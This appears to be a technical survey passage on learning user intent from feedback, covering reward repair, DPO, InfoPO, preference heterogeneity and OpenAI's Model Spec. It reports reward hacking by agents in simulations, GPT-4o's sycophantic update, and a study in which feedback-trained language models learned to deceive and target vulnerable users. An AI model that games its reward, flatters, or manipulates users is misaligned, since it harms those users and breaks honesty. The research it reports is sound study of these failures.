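Many designers have a reward function that is mostly right but that an agent can exploit. In one traffic simulation, a reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway's entry ramp, which kept the motorway fast because nobody else could join it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a proxy reward and learn only a correction:

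repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human behaviour. A user picks the better trajectory in each pair. The method then fits the correction g by minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two penalties. The first penalty keeps g close to zero for both trajectories when the proxy ranked the pair correctly. The second applies when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly and keeps g close to zero for the preferred trajectory, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the reward of the rejected one.

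The penalties reflect an assumption that proxy rewards usually fail by valuing something too highly. In a simulated gardening task, the agent should water all the tomatoes in a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few of the tomatoes. With the ordinary loss, preferences for the reference trajectories raised the reward of everything in them, and the agent learned to copy the reference policy. The penalties removed the incentive to stand at the sprinkler but kept the proxy's reward for watering the other tomatoes, so the agent went on to try watering them. Keeping the proxy's reward for untried behaviour is the reverse of OPAC's pessimism about actions that are rare in the data, and it is reasonable only because the user judges the new behaviour in the next round.

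The researchers tested the method on this task, the traffic simulation, and simulations of pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment for diabetes. After two rounds, it did better than every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the ordinary loss. The final policy was better than the reference policy in all four tasks. A random reference policy worked about as well, since the reference policy's role is to provide a contrast.

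The amount of feedback was still large. Each round paired every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, which took 361 comparisons in the gardening and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the lockdown task. At three to five seconds per comparison, which Christiano and colleagues measured for short clips, 6,241 comparisons would take five to nine hours, and judging a complete lockdown policy would surely take longer. A program made all the comparisons using the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. Doubling the noise worsened the results in the gardening task.

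Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show how the repair can stop too early. Suppose a delivery robot's proxy reward is 4 for an alley, 3 for a canal path, 1 for the main road and 0 for a park, and that the reference policy takes the main road. The robot first tries the alley. The user prefers the main road, so the method lowers the alley's reward, and the robot moves on to the canal path. If the canal path is the user's favourite, one comparison was enough to fix the reward. But if the user likes the park best and still prefers the canal path to the main road, the proxy already ranks those two routes correctly, so the method makes no more changes and the robot never tries the park. The researchers describe a version with extra exploration that would prevent this, but it isn't practical for large problems, and they did not use it in the main experiments.

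They prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes a user who judges by regret and never makes mistakes, whereas the simulated users compared trajectories by their summed rewards, with some noise. Two other failures show how much the method relies on the proxy. In the gardening task, the method couldn't reach near-optimal behaviour when the proxy was a random network. In the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse, so the reward still contained errors an agent could exploit.

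### What takes the place of the missing reward

Each method avoids a different part of the reward, and something the designer supplied takes its place.

| Method | What it has to be given | What it can leave unknown | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic policy fusion | Task Q-values and scored old trajectories | How potential shaping divides the user's score between steps | The temperatures and threshold, which set how much the preference counts and when it has had enough |
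| Steering during a run | A policy trained on demonstrations and the user's input each time | The whole reward, including why the user wants this | The demonstrators' idea of an acceptable plan |
| Policy gradient steering | Access to the network's internal activity and scored trajectories | How a score divides between steps, and the scale of the scores | A limit on how far the policy may change, and the policy's existing habits |
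| Reward repair | A proxy reward, a reference policy and new comparisons each round | Whatever the proxy already gets right | The proxy's values wherever the user's comparisons don't contradict them |

Potential shaping doesn't affect fusion, because the shift in the intent Q-values cancels when the agent turns them into probabilities, and again when it subtracts the average to update the temperature. Fusion does depend on scale, so if the user doubled all their scores, the preference would count twice as much relative to the task. In policy gradient steering, doubling the scores doubles v, but the method then halves α to keep the policy within the same limit. The adjustment stays the same, so a user who cares a great deal and a user who hardly cares get an equally large change.

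Of the four methods, only reward repair produces a full reward function, which a designer can use to train new policies. But the comparisons don't determine how the correction is divided between steps. The penalties apply to the correction's sum over each trajectory, so they don't rule out potential shaping. A repaired reward can therefore fail in a new environment, as the shaped delivery rewards did.

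None of these methods finds a preference that the feedback doesn't reflect. Suppose the delivery robot learned to save time by driving over a flower bed. If the user scores its old trips only on how quiet they were, the robot would become quieter but still drive over the flowers. Staying close to the original policy protects the user only as far as that policy was acceptable. Unlike Lazzati and Metelli's cautious choice, it also doesn't limit the loss over all the rewards the user might have.

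Some requirements are better imposed as fixed constraints than inferred from feedback. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) keeps a language-model agent frozen and trains a small policy to choose how the agent carries out each task. Each complete choice gets a single score, and the learner must infer which other choices that score is evidence about. The learner treats the preferences a user states at the start as a first estimate that later scores can revise, but it never tries an action that external constraints rule out, however uncertain it is about what the user would like.

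## What do users' ratings reveal about intent in language-model assistants?

A chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, which the model selects one at a time. The user gives the whole answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or picks the better of two answers. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user objected to the tone, the third sentence or the conclusion. With agents, one rating can cover even more, since someone who wanted a flight may judge dozens of searches, questions and clicks by whether the ticket is right.

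Knox and colleagues distinguish two nested problems. In the outer problem, the user and the model take turns, and a whole reply is a single action. In the inner problem, the model builds that reply token by token, without interacting with the user. The training method behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, gives the last token the learned score for the whole reply and every other token a reward of zero.

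### Training directly on comparisons

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation, or DPO, in 2023. It trains the language model on comparisons directly, without reinforcement learning. It starts from the same formula that gave the delivery robot's policy under a penalty for departing from its old behaviour. If π_ref is the model before training and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

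π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the request, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore adjusts the model to minimise

−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)])

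where σ is the logistic function, y₊ is the answer the person chose and y₋ is the one they rejected. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than before.

The cancelled term is the unknown per-request shift that Kallus describes, so implicit rewards can't be compared across requests. If a recipe scores 2 and a piece of tax advice scores 1, the user didn't necessarily value the recipe more.

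The comparisons also don't determine the probabilities of answers that nobody judged. Suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, and nobody has judged C. With β = 0.5, DPO's loss is lowest when A is about 4.9 times as likely as B. The new probabilities could be about 0.42, 0.08 and 0.50, or about 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. In the second case, training on a preference for A has made A less likely. The loss is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

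The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, but potential shaping changes the individual terms, so they don't measure how much the user values each token. Suppose an answer has an opening, worth nothing in itself, and an ending. A careful opening can lead to an ending worth 3 or 0 to the user, and a hasty one to an ending worth 1 or 0. If the original model chooses between the two options for each part with equal probability and β = 1, perfect training gives the careful opening an implicit reward of 0.53 and the good ending after it 0.64. The opening gets credit because it can lead to a valuable ending. Someone who read these numbers as the user's values would wrongly conclude that the user likes careful openings almost as much as good endings.

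### A conversation as a series of one-step choices

People usually judge replies in the middle of a conversation, but common training methods treat each reply as if it ended the task. Knox and colleagues find this in the training of ChatGPT, of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and of an early Anthropic assistant. It amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, which they call an unexplained decision. Consider two replies to a user who asks for a flight next week:

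| Reply | Value to the user now | Value at the next turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the dates and suggest a flight | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask which dates suit | −1 | 5 | 4 |

One-step training teaches the model to give the kind of reply raters prefer. Raters who consider only the current reply prefer a guess at what the user meant, while those who look ahead prefer a clarifying question. The second preference reflects an advantage rather than a reward, but mistaking it for a reward is harmless here. When a rater picks the guess, the comparison doesn't show whether they like quick guesses or didn't think about the next turn.

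To train the model on how conversations turn out in the long run, a developer would have to choose a discount factor, which can't be inferred from comparisons of single replies. Knox and colleagues would rather learn the reward for this kind of training with the regret model. But the known method needs an estimate of the optimal advantages that changes at every training step, which they acknowledge is a research challenge for language models.

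### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version's responses as sycophantic. They flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

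OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI initially thought that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

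A modest increase in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher total as long as thumbs ratings have less than half the weight of the primary signal. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though users' opinions haven't changed.

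OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, users seemed to like the update. But these tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so they had the same weakness as the feedback that OpenAI had added to training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

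This account is good evidence that real users can give favourable ratings to behaviour that a developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. Separately, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their own views.

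In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could expose flattery that pleases users at first but disappoints them later. But it would make credit assignment harder, because a user's satisfaction after a month depends on hundreds of answers and on much else.

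Experiments with simulated users better isolate the effect of the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from users played by other models. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with vulnerable users. Further safety training and automated judges helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach manipulation but doesn't measure how often that happens in deployed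 assistants.

### When users want different things

All the methods so far fit one reward to everyone's feedback. Suppose half of an assistant's users like short answers and half like long ones, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model:

| Answer | Value to users who like brevity | Value to users who like detail | Reward fitted to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
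| Long | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The fitted reward describes a person who barely cares about length and slightly prefers medium answers. No user has these preferences, but the reward predicts the combined choices exactly. Across all users, the medium answer beats each of the others 61% of the time, and the short and long answers split evenly. The log-odds sum to zero around the cycle, so Xing's test detects no problem, and neither does a test on held-out comparisons.

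The compromise serves everyone fairly well in this case, but it can also fail a minority badly. Suppose three quarters of users slightly prefer medical advice without a warning about a rare allergy, by 1 point, while the remaining quarter have the allergy and prefer the warning by 5. The answer without the warning wins 55% of the comparisons, although the answer with it is better by half a point on average. The same problem arose with the delivery user who needed the back door every fourth day, except that here the needs vary between people rather than between days.

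In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when such differences are hidden, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Their alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one, so a wide range can indicate that raters disagree. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, it detected the conflict between the two. Using the ranges to avoid risky answers also made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

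### Inferring what kind of user is asking

If the developer knows the two groups in the length example, one comparison is almost enough to tell which group a user belongs to. Someone who picks the short answer over the long one has a 98% probability of liking brevity. The assistant can then give them a short answer, worth 4, instead of a medium one, worth 3.

Discovering the groups requires several comparisons from the same person. If each user makes one anonymous comparison, no algorithm can distinguish the data from what we would see if everyone had the fitted reward in the table. If each user compares the short and long answers twice, their two choices agree 96% of the time, whereas under the fitted reward they would agree only half the time. A developer who removes user identities from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data therefore also removes the evidence that users differ.

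*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses an expectation–maximisation algorithm to learn hidden groups of users, alternating between estimating each user's group and refitting each group's reward. It then trains one model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the length example, this would select the medium answer. In the paper's experiments, the method raised win rates over ordinary training by more than 16% on average, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. This is a fairer compromise rather than personalisation, because the model still gives everyone the same kind of answer.

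A method that personalises has to decide how much to trust a few ratings. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI conceded that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised more ways to adjust the model. But in its fuller account, OpenAI said that memory of a user had in some cases made sycophancy worse. An assistant may serve someone better by learning that they like brevity, but perhaps not by learning that they like agreement.

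### Learning from comparisons of whole interactions

With a chatbot, users may become satisfied only after several exchanges, and a comparison of complete conversations can capture this. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study how a learner should add new comparisons of this kind to an existing dataset. Their algorithm, PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over how the environment works. After fitting both to the old data, it repeats four steps:

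1. Draw two rewards and two models of the environment at random from the distributions.
2. Compute the best policy for each pair.
3. Run both policies and ask the rater which trajectory is better.
4. Update the distributions.

At the end, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment. Both policies in a comparison are plausible candidates for the best one, so the comparisons are mostly about behaviour that the learner might deploy. Basic DPO doesn't collect comparisons of new behaviour. Agnihotri and colleagues compared PSPL with DPO in simulated tasks and concluded that finding the best policy requires new comparisons.

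Their rater can be wrong in two ways. The true reward is a list of weights θ, but the rater judges by their own version, ϑ, which differs from θ by random errors of typical size 1/λ. The rater also makes mistakes when choosing, as in the Bradley–Terry model. As before, β is how carefully the rater chooses, and λ is how well they know the true reward. In simulations, PSPL found better policies as either β or λ rose.

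The guaranteed loss of PSPL's final policy is of order

√(S²AH³ / K)

where K is the number of new comparisons and S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. Four times as many comparisons halve it. This seems too optimistic for a single rater with a low λ. Unlimited answers from that person would determine ϑ, but they contain no information about how ϑ differs from θ. Like other bounds that grow with the number of states, it is also of little use for a chatbot.

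Agnihotri and colleagues also suggest that λ can describe how closely one user matches the general population. On that reading, θ is what people want on average and ϑ is what this user wants. PSPL returns a policy for θ, but a personal assistant would need one for ϑ. The assistant could then respect the difference between θ and ϑ as the user's preference instead of treating it as an error.

PSPL did better than earlier methods in two small simulated control tasks and in image generation, but Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test it on conversations. In the image experiment, each trajectory was the full series of steps that turned noise into a picture. The researchers scored the pictures with a learned reward, so the higher scores don't show that people liked the pictures more.

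### Rewarding questions that change what the agent does

A conversation can fail even though the agent asked the right question. If the agent learns the user's travel dates by asking and then books the trip incorrectly, an outcome score of zero penalises the question along with the booking error. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to give the question separate credit.

Kong and colleagues start from a common method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several conversations for the same request and makes the actions in above-average ones more likely. If all the conversations get the same score, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. Kong and colleagues sampled five conversations per request. Early in training, all five scored the same for 31% to 42% of requests in two of their benchmarks, and for 76% to 81% in the hardest one.

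InfoPO adds a reward for each turn. After the agent acts and the user replies, the method looks at what the agent did next. It calculates how likely the model was to take that next action given the user's reply, and how likely it would have been if the reply had been replaced with "No information found." The reward for the turn is

average over the next action's tokens of [log P(token | with the reply) − log P(token | without it)]

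Suppose the agent asks which airport the user wants, the user answers "Boston", and the agent then searches for flights from Boston. If the relevant token has a probability of 0.8 with the reply and 0.1 without it, the token contributes log 8 = 2.08, whereas it would contribute 0 if the reply made no difference. The method doesn't need extra conversations because it only scores the existing text twice, with and without the reply.

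InfoPO then combines this reward with the outcome:

advantage = outcome advantage + w · g · information advantage, with g = 1 / (1 + exp(s/T))

Here w is a fixed weight, T is a temperature, and s is the spread of outcome scores among the five conversations. When all five fail, s is zero, g is at its maximum of one half, and the model learns only from the information reward. As the outcomes start to differ, g falls towards zero and the model learns more from the outcome scores.

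The researchers trained two small language models on tasks such as travel planning, writing code with a user, and customer service. The table gives average scores over all the tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate g | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task outcome | 0.312 | 0.319 |

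These averages combine success rates with other scores, so they are useful mainly for comparing rows. InfoPO beat the best alternative by 11% for one model and 16% for the other. Without the task outcome, InfoPO did not improve Qwen3-4B. To help the user, an agent needs a reason to make good use of the information it gets. The gains were small in customer service, the hardest benchmark, where InfoPO agents succeeded in only 10% to 24% of cases.

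Kong and colleagues checked whether the reward just encourages chatter. Of the turns with the highest information rewards, 59% were targeted questions about details the task required, and 12% were generic open questions. Generic questions became much more common without the gate. During training on the travel and coding tasks, the agents at first took more turns, then settled into asking early and acting afterwards.

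They also prove that a minimum amount of information is necessary. If a user has one of M equally likely intents and the agent must identify it with probability 1 − δ, the information rewards must add up on average to at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). For eight intents, this is 2.08 if the agent must always be right, and 1.56 if it may be wrong one time in ten. The proof compares the agent's behaviour after a reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies. The trained system uses the fixed "No information found" message instead, so its reward can be positive just because that message puts the agent off.

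More importantly, the reward measures how much a reply changes the agent's next action, not whether the reply is true. A hurried user who gives the wrong date changes the search as much as one who gives the right date. Language models played all the users, and the choice of model affected the results. In customer service, the same trained agent scored 0.173 with the usual simulated user and 0.215 with a stronger model in that role. A conversation's outcome depends partly on the user, which is one more reason not to treat it as a judgment of the agent's choices.

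### Instructions as evidence of intent

Users can state what they want, so assistants don't have to infer everything from ratings. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also wants models to go beyond specific instructions and to use judgement in situations those instructions don't address.

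According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. The model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference. It should check with the user when a mistake would have serious consequences, for example when an agent that pays bills automatically finds that a payee's bank details have changed.

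Two of the Model Spec's provisions address the failure in GPT-4o. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the Spec also warns against optimising for immediate approval, and against the opposite error, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as their decision not to send it.

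This gives a developer a reason, not available from the thumbs data alone, to discount a thumbs-up for flattery. It doesn't determine how much weight a rating should get when it conflicts with an instruction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so for now the Spec is better evidence of the company's aims than of how its assistants interpret their users.
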